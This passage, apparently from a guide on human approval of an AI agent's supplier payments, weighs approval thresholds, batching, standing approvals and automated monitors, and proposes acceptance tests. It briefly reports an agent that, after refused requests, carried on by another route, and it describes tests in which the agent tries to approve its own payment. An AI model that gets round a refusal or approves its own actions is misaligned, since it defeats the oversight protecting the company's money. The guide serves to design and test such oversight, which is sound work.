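| Lower the threshold, so that 10% need approval | 200 | 400 minutes | Managers see more payments but may read each less carefully |
| Raise the threshold, so that 2% need approval | 40 | 80 minutes | 40 more payments a day go out without a manager seeing them |
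| Group 40 of the payments into eight batches, at four minutes each | 48 | 112 minutes | Each batched payment gets 48 seconds instead of two minutes |
| Give standing approval to 30 regular payments | 50 | 100 minutes | Nobody examines those 30 on the day |

Raising the threshold so that managers are asked less often can be safer, but only if they use the extra time to look more closely. If *q* is the share of harmful payments that reach a manager, and *c* is the share of those that the manager catches, then managers stop *q* × *c* of all harmful payments. With a low threshold, *q* might be 90% and *c* only 40%, so managers stop 36%. With a higher threshold, *q* might fall to 60%, but if less hurried managers catch 70% of those, they stop 42%.

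Yan's study gives reason to doubt that they will. One group of 35 people set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts they received fell from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only 40% of the agent's excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action. The standing permissions themselves caused little of this difference. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

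Batches save time only if managers spend less time on each payment, but a batch can still improve the review by showing related payments together. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

Standing approvals tend to grow too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how standing rules reduce interruptions but "silently widen the trusted surface".

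The manufacturer's policy doesn't permit standing approvals, because each approval covers one payment or one batch. If the finance director adds them, each should name one supplier account, a maximum amount, a number of payments and an end date. South suggests limiting the number of uses because this caps the damage even if a revocation arrives late. Payments made under them should still count towards the supplier's running total.

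The policy engine should also refuse requests that need no human judgement, such as those involving duplicate invoices or blocked suppliers, before a manager sees them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a monitor that blocked forbidden or unclear actions reduced the number of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The agent still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. However, the monitor blocked far more legitimate work when it had access to only part of the agent's activity.

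### Acceptance measures

Before the agent handles real payments, the company should decide how well the approval process has to work. No standard sets targets for this, so the ones below are examples.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Risky payments caught | Planted payments that managers refuse, as a share of those that reach them | At least 90% |
| Legitimate payments delayed | Genuine requests that managers wrongly refuse or leave unanswered for four hours, as a share of all genuine requests | At most 2% |
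| Time to answer | Time from request to answer, for the median request and the slowest 5% | Median under 30 minutes, slowest 5% under four hours |
| Approvals by the wrong party | Approvals that the bank accepts from an agent, the clerk, an excluded manager or an unknown key | None |

The company should have its bank reject the planted payments even if managers approve them. The tests should also be rare, because managers who expect them will read more carefully than usual. Two a week among about 400 requests would give roughly 100 tests a year. If managers caught 80 of those 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%, so a change of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

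A refusal should count as a catch only if the money stays in the account. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route. The testers should check whether a refused payment goes out later as a standing order or in smaller parts.

The company has to read the first two measures together, because a process can improve on one by getting worse on the other. In Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At those rates, if a company handled 2,000 harmless payments a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block 170 of them, and the two stages together would block eight. The figures for misses came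 from only 52 real cases.

Approvals need a minimum response time as well as a maximum. A manager who clears 80 requests in 20 minutes spends 15 seconds on each, on average. That is slightly less time than participants in Hossain and colleagues' study spent when they saw only a short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The approval service should record how long each request was open on the screen, separately from how long it waited in the queue.

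To test for approvals by the wrong party, the company can try to approve a payment:

- from a browser session that the agent controls
- with the clerk's phone
- as the manager who entered the supplier's details
- with a key that the company never registered

If even one attempt succeeds, the company should delay the launch. Even if 70 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 4%, and it takes about 300 attempts without a success to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Repeating the same test adds little, so the attempts should cover different pages, devices and models, and the company should run them again whenever one of these changes.
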